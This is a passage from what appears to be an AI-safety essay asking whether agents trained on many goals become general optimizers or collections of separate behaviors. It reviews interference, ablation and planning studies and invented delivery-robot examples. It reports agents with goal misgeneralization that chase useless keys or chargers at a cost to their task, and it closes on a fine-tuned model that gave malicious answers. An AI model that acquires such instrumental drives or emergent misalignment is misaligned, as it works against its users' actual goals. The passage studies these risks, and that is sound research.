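Training on different domains mostly changed different neurons, although the overlap was sometimes well above chance. But mathematics and question answering used many of the same neurons. Ding and colleagues conclude that training on question answering harmed mathematics performance by changing neurons that mathematics also relies on. Training on closing a drawer did similar damage in the two-weight example.

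They express the damage as a sum of two terms. Let g be the gradient of the loss on mathematics at the end of the mathematics stage, and let δ be the change that later training makes to the weights. The loss on mathematics then changes by

g · δ + ½‖δ‖²κ

where κ is a weighted average of the curvature of the loss along the way. After successful training on mathematics, g should be close to zero, so the first term may be small whatever the direction of δ. The second term can still be large if δ points in a direction to which mathematics is sensitive. In the two-weight example, g is zero, δ has length 1 and κ is 2, so the loss rises by 1.

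### Undoing the damage

To test this account, Ding and colleagues reversed some of the changes from the question-answering stage without further training. They chose neurons that were active in both domains and had changed a lot, in a direction that conflicted with the changes from mathematics training. Reversing 1.3% of the changes recovered 20% of the lost mathematics performance, while reversing a random 1.3% made mathematics slightly worse. A broader selection, which included attention weights and covered 9.8% of the changes, recovered 57%. Question answering lost only 0.13 points.

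This is causal evidence that much of the damage lay in a small part of the network. It is weaker evidence about shared activity, because when the researchers ignored activity and selected neurons only by the size and direction of the change, they still recovered 18%. Ignoring either the size or the direction cut the recovery to about 10%.

The curvature measurements are mixed too. At the end of the mathematics stage, the loss on mathematics curved 4.5 times as sharply along the selected changes as along random changes matched by layer. By the end of the question-answering stage, the curvature along the selected changes was negative. All the experiments used single training runs, though a model from another family showed a smaller drop in performance and recovery of the same kind.

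The refresher restored nearly all of the lost ability and reduced performance in the other domains only slightly, which suggests that later training had disturbed the ability without erasing it. This result also weakens the inference from interference to separate skills, because disturbing machinery that the domains share could produce the same drop and quick recovery. However, the activity measurements cannot establish that such machinery exists. Mathematics and question answering both involve reading English and reasoning in writing, so a neuron can be active in both without belonging to a common problem-solving procedure.

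### Aligned gradients before damage

*One Step, One Lead* describes a more controlled test of whether gradients predict harm. The researchers gave a language model one training step on mathematics and then one on chat. They measured whether the chat step made a fixed set of answers to other mathematics problems less likely, and compared the two domains' gradients at the starting point.

In one set of 16 trials, the gradients were aligned in nine, but some of these nine still showed substantial damage. Across 32 trials, the correlation between gradient conflict and damage was −0.19, too weak to distinguish from zero. Damage correlated more strongly with how far the chat step reversed an effect of the mathematics step, which had made some tokens less likely. That correlation was 0.40, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.69.

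The gradients covered only the last block and the output layer, about 2.5% of the network's parameters, and each training step used two prompts. Gradient conflict elsewhere in the network might have predicted the damage better, but the result agrees with what Mueller, Dredze and Andrews found in image recognition. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the angle between two gradients whether one task will harm another, let alone whether the two tasks use the same procedure.

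### Removing parts of a network

Ablation is a more direct test of whether two tasks use the same parts of a network. If disabling one part harms only opening and disabling another harms only closing, the two tasks depend at least partly on different machinery. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation.

Researchers have rarely run such tests on the agents they have most often used to study interference. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes separate subnetworks for steering toward a crab and toward a shell. It reports no earlier work on the internal structure of multitask agents that receive a task input. Most of the evidence therefore comes from other kinds of networks.

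That evidence depends heavily on the size of the parts examined, so the same network can look general-purpose at one scale and specialized at another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) covers six tasks and five language models, and identifies a circuit for each task, meaning a small set of parts that accounts for the model's behavior on it. When the parts were whole attention heads and blocks of neurons, accuracy on a task fell about as much when another task's circuit was disabled as when its own was. When the parts were individual neurons, the circuits were much more specific and overlapped only between closely related tasks.

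Counting neurons can also give a different impression from measuring their importance, because a few shared neurons may matter more than many specialized ones. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, most of the neurons critical to any of four tasks, such as captioning pictures and reading text in them, were critical to only one. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examines models that score answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Disabling the neurons common to both objectives lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while disabling those specific to either objective lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

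Neurons may be the wrong units for measuring shared computation. Suppose opening a drawer depends on a quantity a and closing it depends on b, but one neuron carries a + b and another carries a − b. Both neurons respond during opening and closing, and disabling either neuron harms both tasks. But the two quantities are still separate, so setting a to zero while preserving b would harm only opening.

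In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for separation of this kind. They trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks from cognitive science, using known correct outputs instead of rewards. They then compared a task in which the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus with one in which it must report which of two stimuli is stronger.

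The researchers scored how selectively an ablation harmed one task and spared the other. In one type of network, disabling individual neurons scored 0.00, so no separation was visible. When they searched for combinations of neurons, the score rose to 0.37 for combinations at right angles to one another and 0.47 for less restricted ones. In networks with a different activation function, disabling individual neurons already scored 0.59.

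A network can therefore use the same neurons for two tasks and still process them separately. Overlap among active neurons, including the overlap between mathematics and question answering, is thus limited evidence of shared computation. But Saha and colleagues chose two tasks with no computational requirements in common, so we would expect separation even in a network that shares computation wherever it is useful. A harder test would use tasks that do have requirements in common, such as opening and closing a drawer.

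### Several goals in a maze-solving network

Some of the clearest evidence of multiple goals comes from a network trained on one task. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

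They looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two. Three distances, including the one from the decision point to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after they controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. An agent minimizing travel time would respond only to the number of steps, so seeing cheese nearby seems to trigger the network's pursuit of it.

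Mini and colleagues then looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations that correspond to places in the maze) tracked the location of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these activations with ones from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of mazes. Activations from a different maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in 11%. The channels carry mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

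The researchers could also redirect the network by raising one of its 32,768 activations at that stage. The network then often went to the corresponding place in the maze, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner, and never as well as moving the cheese itself, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

The findings fit shard theory's picture of context-dependent goals. Alex Turner, who helped propose the theory, also co-wrote the paper. But the goals came from a single reward that fitted two descriptions during training, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. They did not come from training on many tasks, and no interference between tasks was involved.

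The network's route-finding also seems less specialized than its goals. If editing a location is enough to send the network somewhere new, then some of the same route-finding procedure serves many goals, at least within mazes. It is unclear whether this involves any search, because a network could have learned which way to turn for each destination without comparing routes.

### Planning inside a game-playing agent

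Sokoban provides better evidence of search. In this puzzle, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from reward alone. It had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure, though its network repeats its computation three times before each move.

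The researchers counted the agent as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the agent's activations which way it would later push a box from each square. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the agent started with a short route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one. Its plans also became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before moving.

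To test whether the plans guide the agent, researchers altered its activations to represent a longer route than it would normally take. In puzzles where the agent had to walk around an obstacle, it took the longer route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. In puzzles about pushing a box, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Alterations based on random probes succeeded in at most 34% of cases on average.

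In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a similar agent. Some channels represent future moves in particular directions. Weights between these channels extend a path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative. When paths conflict, the one with the strongest activation suppresses the others.

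In an ablation, erasing what 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 remaining channels in the same way cut it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%. The path channels therefore matter more, even when the number of channels is the same.

This comes close to the definition of an optimizer, because the agent compares possible routes by where they lead. It also bears on the problem of reachability, since training by reward can evidently build a search procedure one small step at a time, at least in this kind of network. But the agent has learned only one task. It can plan for new arrangements of boxes and targets, but always with the goal of getting boxes onto targets. It may be a mesa-optimizer, but this evidence doesn't show that it is goal-general.

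The network's design also suits the game, since its channels have the same grid layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a simplified version of Pac-Man, and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. A more direct test for a single general optimizer would be to train such an agent on several games with different goals and check whether it uses the same channels to plan in all of them.

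### Shared computation without search

Tasks can also share a lot of computation without sharing a planner. In one of the language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the parts that the tasks' circuits shared were mostly blocks of neurons, plus a few attention heads with general-purpose roles. Such parts could be useful for nearly any text task, whether or not the model ever compares possible actions.

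Separate pathways can also serve a single goal. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Leela Chess Zero, a network that plays at grandmaster level even without its usual tree search. They traced which internal features affect the probability of each candidate move and found largely parallel pathways for different moves. All of these moves serve the goal of winning, but an observer who saw only the pathways might take them for separate behaviors.

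The same network can compare options without searching reliably. In one position, White could give checkmate immediately, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. A search one move ahead would have found the mate. Lin and colleagues trace the error to features that put too much weight on a defensive consideration.

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose the best move in tic-tac-toe. The trained models found the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup. The original models did so in at most 8%, even when forced to answer in the required format.

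Training mainly changed which information was prominent inside the best model. In a middle layer, differences between early and late stages of the game became much clearer, but strategic situations, such as having to block the opponent, remained only weakly visible. When the board was rotated or mirrored, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board in characters instead of describing it in words.

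So one network with one set of features handled every position, and Nagar and Tan attribute its improvement to better use of information already in the prompt, not to search. But the models were small, and they wrote out some reasoning before each move. Any search in that text might not show up in their representations of the board.

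## Whether interference reveals inner structure

Premise 3 of the reconstructed argument connects what happens during training to what the trained network contains. If a goal-general optimizer would mostly gain from each added goal, interference is a sign of separate behaviors. Premise 5 extends the pattern to larger systems. Two networks small enough to work out by hand show that the connection in premise 3 fails for gradient conflict, the most commonly measured kind of interference.

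### One rule learned under constant conflict

Suppose a network controls how a hand moves a drawer. The goal g is +1 for a pull and −1 for a push, and the right action is simply a = g. The network receives the goal at half its size and computes

a = b + w(0.5g)

where b and w are its only weights. The loss for each goal is ½(a − g)², so the gradient with respect to (b, w) is

(a − g)(1, 0.5g)

Training starts from b = w = 0, which gives an action of 0 for both goals. The gradients are then (−1, −0.5) for the pull and (1, −0.5) for the push. Their dot product is −0.75 and each has a squared length of 1.25, so their cosine is −0.6. The two goals require opposite changes to b but the same change to w. The sum of the gradients is (0, −1), so a step of size t leaves b at 0 and raises w by t.

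In the later steps, as long as b is 0, the errors for the two goals are still equal and opposite, at 0.5w − 1 and 1 − 0.5w. As w grows, both gradients get shorter but keep their directions, so the cosine between them stays at −0.6 as long as any error remains. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.5t. With t = 0.4, w goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.72 and 0.976, and approaches 2. At w = 2, the loss is zero for both goals and the network computes a = g.

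The goals conflicted throughout training, but the network learned one rule that works for both. The rule also works for goals outside the training set, so given a goal of 0.3, the network outputs 0.3. The network is therefore goal-general, but it does no search, because it never predicts a result or compares two actions. Like the thermostat described earlier, it uses a common procedure but is not an optimizer.

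A specialist trained only on the pull would end at b = 0.8 and w = 0.4. It would output the correct 1 for a pull, but 0.6 for a push. It would also learn faster. With t = 0.4, its error halves at every step, while the joint network's falls by a fifth. After five steps, the specialist's error is 0.03 and the joint network's is 0.33. A researcher who compared them at that point would report negative transfer, although only the joint network is approaching the general rule.

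The amount of conflict depends on the units of the input. If the network receives cg instead of 0.5g, the cosine is −(1 − c²)/(1 + c²), which is zero for c = 1 and +0.6 for c = 2. With a small enough step size, training ends at the rule a = g in every case.

### Separate answers without conflict

The second network is a table with one entry for each goal, a₊ for the pull and a₋ for the push. The gradients are (a₊ − 1, 0) and (0, a₋ + 1), and their dot product is always zero, so the goals never conflict. Training ends with a₊ = 1 and a₋ = −1, the same actions as before. But the table shares nothing between the goals and has no entry for 0.3. Hubinger and colleagues give tables as an example of a model that will never be a mesa-optimizer, because a table learns the output for each input independently.

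*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a case closely similar to both examples. An agent sees one of two contexts and earns a reward of 1 if it picks the matching action. Each context has its own weight, and both share a bias toward one action or the other. The cosine between the two contexts' gradients is −0.5 at every setting of the weights. Supervised training still leads to the right action in both contexts without stalling. Removing the shared bias turns the network into a lookup table and removes the interference.

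Tasks can therefore conflict while sharing a procedure, and they can use separate procedures without conflicting. The near-orthogonal updates reported in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* don't settle which is present, since a lookup table would produce them too. In larger networks, *ForkMerge* (2023) reports no strong correlation between gradient conflict and negative transfer, which can even be worse when gradients agree closely. In *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025), giving each task its own normalization made many gradients in an image network nearly orthogonal. The effect of such a small design change is weak evidence about whether the tasks use the same features.

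### A stronger version of the argument

The argument is stronger if it relies on performance rather than gradient conflict. Suppose researchers train a joint agent and specialists with equal practice, balance the rewards and the critic, give the network ample capacity, and wait until the learning curves level off. If the joint agent still does worse on many tasks, the ordinary explanations are mostly ruled out. If adding goals to the training set also never helps the agent with unseen goals that its input can express, the two results together would count against a goal-general optimizer.

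An experiment in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* gives some reason to expect performance to be more informative than gradients. The researchers split a set of clothing pictures into two halves and trained a network to classify one half. Adding the other half as a second task improved accuracy on new pictures, but adding it with shuffled labels, which left nothing useful to learn, reduced accuracy. The second task therefore helped or harmed as one would expect from what the tasks had in common. But in both cases, sharpness and two other properties of the loss surface were no worse than in single-task training.

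A finding should multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the finding if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. The example below uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic, starting from even odds between a collection of goal-specific behaviors and a goal-general optimizer.

| Finding | Probability if a collection | Probability if an optimizer | Ratio | New belief in a collection |
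|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some gradients conflict | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Negative transfer in an ordinary benchmark comparison | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Negative transfer that survives good tuning, with no gain on unseen goals | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 89% |

The first finding is weak evidence because it is likely under both hypotheses. The second is somewhat stronger, but badly scaled rewards or a poor critic could hold back an optimizer too. Even a collection of separate behaviors is less likely to produce the third finding than the other two, since the behaviors can share perception and simple skills. The third is still the most informative because an optimizer would so rarely produce it.

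Repeating a weak test adds less evidence when the results are not independent. Ten independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise the belief from 50% to about 64%. Ten papers that measure conflict on Meta-World with similar agents and the same reward functions would raise it less, because their results are far from independent.

The same probabilities determine what to conclude when interference is absent. If negative transfer has a probability of 0.7 for a collection of separate behaviors and 0.5 for a single general optimizer, then its absence has probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, and observing it lowers belief in a collection from 50% to 37.5%. So if the Atari results count as evidence for separate behaviors, the humanoid agents and language models that gained from joint training count as evidence against them.

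Published experiments come close to only parts of the third finding. Kong and colleagues found harm that a larger plain transformer did not remove, but they did not test on unseen goals. Nauman and colleagues tested an agent on new objects, but their joint agents mostly did better than specialists. Even a clear result against a single optimizer should raise our confidence in intermediate designs, such as separate behaviors that share a model of the world, as well as in the other hypothesis.

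### How interference could favor search

Premise 3 also leaves out how interference affects what is worth learning. In Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, training has to divide its tuning among the instances, so the less that tasks can share heuristics, the more useful a general search becomes.

A variant of the earlier numerical example shows this. Suppose 100 tasks fall into ten families, each served perfectly by its own set of heuristics. This counts as ten instances in the model, and search supplies about 0.5% of the bits in the best solution. If none of the 100 tasks can share heuristics, search supplies 40%, although the total number of bits per task is only about an eighth as large. An observer who saw only the worse performance might infer that the agent is a collection of habits.

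The tasks in the toy model share a limited budget but do not damage one another. Adding damage can strengthen the effect. With 50 instances and the same budget of 10,000 bits, the best solution has 25 bits of search and a total of 212.5 bits per instance. If interference wastes half of all tuning, because learning one response partly erases another, the best amount of search doubles to 50 bits and the total falls to 125 bits per instance.

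Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example. Evolution has to spread its selection over many different situations, so the responses it tunes directly, such as those of plants, have to be simple. Animals with nervous systems can work out what to do in the situation they are in. Contrary to the reassuring argument, this suggests that developers might make mesa-optimizers less likely by keeping each system's tasks highly restricted.

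### Whether training could get there

However, interference may put the best solution out of gradient descent's reach. The calculation above assumed that interference harms heuristics but does not make a search harder to build. If interference also doubles the training needed to build any given amount of search, the best amount of search returns to 25 bits, which is a larger share of a smaller total. The reachability problem described earlier applies even to that amount.

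*Ray Interference* describes a way in which reinforcement learning can get stuck where supervised learning does not. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of the right action in the two contexts. When the agent learns from its own actions, J₁ changes at a rate of

2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)J₂(1 − J₂)

If J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5, J₁ falls at a rate of about 0.006 while J₂ rises at about 0.10. The agent rarely picks the right action in the first context, so it gets little reward to learn from, and learning in the second context pushes the shared bias the wrong way for the first. Supervised training from the same point would raise J₁, because it provides the correct answer even if the agent would rarely choose it.

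The agent therefore masters one context first and then spends a long time on a plateau, where performance hardly improves. With eight contexts and eight actions, Schaul and colleagues found that agents learned most of the later contexts one at a time, and that each plateau took exponentially longer to leave than the one before. With two contexts, the agent eventually gets both right, and training separate networks or choosing actions at random during training removes the problem. So interference can delay a joint solution without making it impossible, although if the amount of training is fixed, it may end before the agent finds that solution.

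Learning a general procedure can involve similar delays. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on thousands of versions of an image-recognition task, each with the pictures and labels randomly scrambled in a different way. The model saw some labeled examples from one version and then had to classify a new picture. In one run, the loss barely fell for about 35,000 steps, then dropped sharply as the model learned to learn from the examples. Plateaus were longer with more versions, and some runs were still on the plateau after 50,000 steps.

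Surprisingly, the researchers removed the plateau by making part of each batch use the same labels every time, which gave the model something easy to memorize. The model still learned the general method. At least in this experiment, a specialized solution was a step toward a general one, so specialized behavior partway through training would have been a poor predictor of the result.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, report evidence against the reply. They found that training models on several kinds of in-context task together shortened the plateaus, which made each task easier to learn. This result may be compatible with that of Kirsch and colleagues, who added more scramblings of the same pictures, which mainly makes memorizing harder. Kim and colleagues added tasks of different kinds, and some of these may have been easier ways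 to learn a skill that all the tasks needed. Neither study used reinforcement learning, where an agent's performance affects the data it learns from, which could make plateaus worse.

### Two ways that size reduces conflict

At least for gradient conflict, the evidence is mostly against premise 5. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in image networks and small language models but rare in large-scale language model training, where the tasks' gradients are usually aligned or close to orthogonal. This does not show that large models have a common procedure. The conflicts might be rarer because a larger network has more room to keep tasks apart, or because it is better at finding what they share.

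Extra capacity alone can reduce interference. In *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019) proved that wider networks are more likely to have little conflict between the gradients of individual training examples at the start of training. Part of the intuition is the effect of chance described earlier, which brings cosines close to zero whether or not the examples have anything in common. Adding layers had the opposite effect, so the shape of a network matters as well as its number of weights.

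*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) shows how having more units helps a network learn rare tasks. In the paper's mathematical model, a network learns 32 tasks that have no features in common. Each feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task, and a network with N units keeps the N features with the highest utility. If opening the drawer makes up 90% of practice and closing it 10%, and each task has three features with importance 1, 0.5 and 0.1, then the utilities are 0.9, 0.45 and 0.09 for opening, and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 for closing. A network with two units would use both for opening, while a network with three would use the third for closing.

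Once a network has learned the common tasks, their gradients weaken and stop overwriting what it learns about rare ones. When the researchers withheld a rare task for many steps between batches, small networks forgot it each time, while large ones kept enough to build on. The researchers found the same pattern in language models that had to compare pairs of tokens by a hidden order. On the neurons most relevant to this comparison task, they measured the cosine between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task. It averaged 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and about 0.00008 in one with a billion, though it varied by about 0.02 from batch to batch.

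In another small experiment, competition between tasks ended once the shared layer was large enough, which is compatible with the network keeping the tasks completely separate. In *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pairs of tasks, with one shared layer and a separate output for each task. With three units in the layer, none of 100 runs brought the loss close to zero. With four units, 53% did, and with seven or more, every run did. Their theory assumes that the tasks' outputs can be learned independently with enough resources, in which case the network amounts to a collection of logically independent networks.

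*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues for sharing on the grounds that fewer internal representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one. Training large models on many tasks should therefore push them toward a common representation of the world. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks represented pictures in more similar ways. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also argues that diverse tasks drive this convergence, as long as together they cover the structure underlying the data.

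But similarity between two models is different from sharing between two tasks in one model. And separate opening and closing behaviors could use a common representation of drawers just as well as a planner could.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, puts room and sharing into one inequality. Let Z be the shared features, C their capacity in bits, and Yₜ the correct answer to task t. The information that Z carries about each answer, added up over the tasks, satisfies

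Σₜ I(Z; Yₜ) ≤ C + TC

where TC, the total correlation, measures how much the answers overlap. With eight yes-or-no tasks whose answers are unrelated, TC is 0 and the features need 8 bits to serve all of them perfectly. If all eight answers are always the same, TC is 7 and a single bit is enough. With unrelated answers and only 4 bits, the features can carry at most half a bit per task on average, so adding tasks must eventually harm some of them.

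A network can therefore avoid the limit if it has more capacity or if its tasks overlap, and good scores are consistent with either. The inequality also applies only to the answers, not to the procedure that produces them. For example, the routes through two unrelated mazes may have nothing in common, but the same search could find both.

### Telling room from sharing

Kirsch and colleagues found both effects of size in their experiments. Besides the transformers, they trained simple networks that had to recognize each picture's version of the task from that picture alone. The number of versions these networks could learn rose in proportion to their size, as one would expect if each version took up its own share of the weights. But transformers that were large enough and had trained on at least 8,192 versions could handle a seemingly unlimited number, including versions they had never seen.

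Performance on unseen tasks separated the two effects more clearly than performance on the training tasks could have. But the transformers had an advantage besides their size, because the labeled examples identified the new task. The amount of information a network could hold in memory while running was also a better predictor of its ability to learn from examples than its parameter count was. An experiment that varies only the parameter count could therefore miss the more important effect of memory capacity.

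Several measurements at a range of network sizes would help tell the effects apart. The table shows the expected result of each effect alone.

| Measurement, as the network grows | If it gains room | If it finds what tasks share |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between tasks' gradients | Rises toward zero | May rise above zero |
| Transfer, with equal practice | Rises toward zero | Rises above zero |
| Number of tasks it can learn | Grows roughly in proportion to size | Can jump once it finds a common method |
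| Performance on unseen goals | Little change | Improves |
| Harm to one task from disabling parts used for another | Shrinks | Grows |

The first row is the weakest test, since the linear network kept a cosine of −0.6 while learning a common rule. The second row is a better test because extra capacity can remove the harm that one task does to another, but it gives no reason for joint training to beat a specialist of the same design. In parameter-matched comparisons on Meta-World, widened networks did as well as divided ones, but this result is compatible with either column because the comparisons measured only joint performance.

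In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) made the last measurement on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they found the most important 0.1% of neurons and disrupted them while the model did another task. Accuracy on that other task fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5% when they came from different domains. Mathematics, logic and code counted as one domain and shared many neurons, so the models shared neurons within domains while keeping the domains largely separate.

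This seems to reflect capacity more than sharing across domains, but the method could overlook a procedure that the domains share. Han and colleagues chose neurons by comparing two versions of a problem with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron that does the same necessary work in both versions would show no difference, so the method would give it no importance. The tasks also required only a short continuation of a text, which leaves little scope for planning.

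The study also doesn't show a trend with size. GPT-2, the only small model it included, separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. It also could not do the reasoning tasks, which may explain why it lacked these finer divisions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covers models of up to 4 billion parameters, leaves open whether larger ones have enough capacity for a distinct and stable circuit for each task. To find out, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same goals, then repeat the ablations and test unseen goals at each size.

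## Whether separate behaviors would lack shared drives

If all these measurements showed that an agent trained on many goals is a collection of goal-specific behaviors, we could conclude that it also lacks shared drives only if a common drive needs a common procedure. That assumption is missing from the five premises.

### A test for a shared drive

An agent that gathers a resource under many goals may simply need it for all of them. To show a shared drive, it has to keep gathering the resource under goals that do not call for it, and do worse at those goals as a result. For a goal g of this kind, let f(g) be how often the agent gathers the resource anyway, and let c(g) be the performance it gives up by doing so:

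c(g) = J(g, if it ignored the resource) − J(g, as it behaves)

The agent has a shared drive if f and c are both clearly above zero for many such goals. Researchers can estimate the first term of c by removing the resource from otherwise identical episodes.

The agent must lose something by picking up the resource, because otherwise it may just be choosing at random between equally good routes. It must also be able to tell that it does not need the resource. A robot that stops to charge because it misread its battery is mistaken about its situation, which is different from wanting charge.

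This test can miss a danger that people fear. A planner that doesn't value money for its own sake would still seek it under nearly every goal if money helped with nearly all of them. By this test, the planner has no shared drive, but it could be just as dangerous as an agent that has one.

### Four delivery robots

In an invented example, a robot delivers parcels from a depot. Almost every address in its training is too far to reach on one battery charge, so it has to stop at a charger. After training, researchers give it short deliveries that it can easily complete without recharging. Each delivery earns 10 points, minus 1 for every minute the parcel is late, and a stop at the nearest charger makes the parcel 2 minutes late. The robot could work in any of four ways.

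- **Plain planner.** It predicts a score of 10 for going straight and 8 for stopping, so it goes straight. It charges on long deliveries only because it would not arrive otherwise.
- **Charge-valuing planner.** It searches in the same way, but training has left it counting a full charge as worth 3 points in itself. Stopping now comes to 11, so it stops. Training could hardly have corrected this, because on long deliveries the robot had to charge anyway.
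- **Charger-seeking routines.** This robot has no planner, only a separate routine for each district. In every district, driving to a charger helped to earn the reward, so each routine independently learned to approach any charger in sight. It does the same on short deliveries.
- **Landmark routines.** These are also separate, but each learned to charge at a landmark far along its own route, such as a certain bridge. Short deliveries never get that far, so the robot goes straight.

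The table shows what each robot does on a short delivery as the circumstances change.

| Robot | Charger adds 2 minutes | Charger adds 4 minutes | No charger, but an unfamiliar wall socket adds 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain planner | Goes straight | Goes straight | Goes straight |
| Charge-valuing planner | Charges | Goes straight | Uses the socket |
| Charger-seeking routines | Charges | Charges | Goes straight |
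| Landmark routines | Goes straight | Goes straight | Goes straight |

When a charger is 2 minutes out of the way, the charge-valuing planner and the charger-seeking routines both make unnecessary stops at address after address, losing 2 points each time. Both have a shared drive, although only the planner contains a single general optimizer. The two robots without the drive also differ in whether they contain one. An agent made up of separate behaviors may therefore have shared drives or lack them. If most of its tasks reward the same step, its behaviors may all acquire the same habit.

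Structure does affect what a drive can do. The planner that values charge can find a new source of power, while the routines only repeat what worked before, so the planner's drive would be more worrying in a capable agent. But the routines' drive could be harder to train away. If researchers penalized unnecessary stops in one district, the planner might come to value charge less everywhere, whereas the routines for other districts would stay the same.

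### Agents that collect what they no longer need

Video-game agents show something similar on a small scale. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return.

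The agent also sometimes tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying. This looks more like a response to seeing keys than a plan to acquire them. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that such errors can occur without it.

The habit of valuing keys for themselves is easier to see in some mazes than in others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, where an agent with this habit behaves almost like one that wants only chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the key-valuing agent makes long detours and opens the chests later.

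More varied training can remove a habit of this kind. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a game in which an agent gathers apples and can pick up shields, each of which destroys one attacking monster. An agent trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes, and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. An agent trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods with no monsters left, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained in 200-step episodes. Similarly, training could correct the delivery robot's unnecessary stops only if it included short deliveries with a penalty for lateness.

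In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language model GPT-OSS-20B would go toward useless keys while trying to reach a goal square in a small grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and succeeded every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of episodes, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key.

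In another version, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of episodes. It reached the goal in 71.4% of them, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. With 100 pairs of episodes, a gap of four points could easily be due to chance, and the model's individual moves were slightly more accurate with the key present. So the model's preference for the key is fairly clear, but it is uncertain whether the key made the model less likely to reach the goal. All these experiments also used a single kind of goal, whereas a shared drive has to appear under many kinds.

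### Bad advice and rigged tests

Research on language models comes closer to the case of many goals. Researchers train a model on one narrow task and check how it behaves on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

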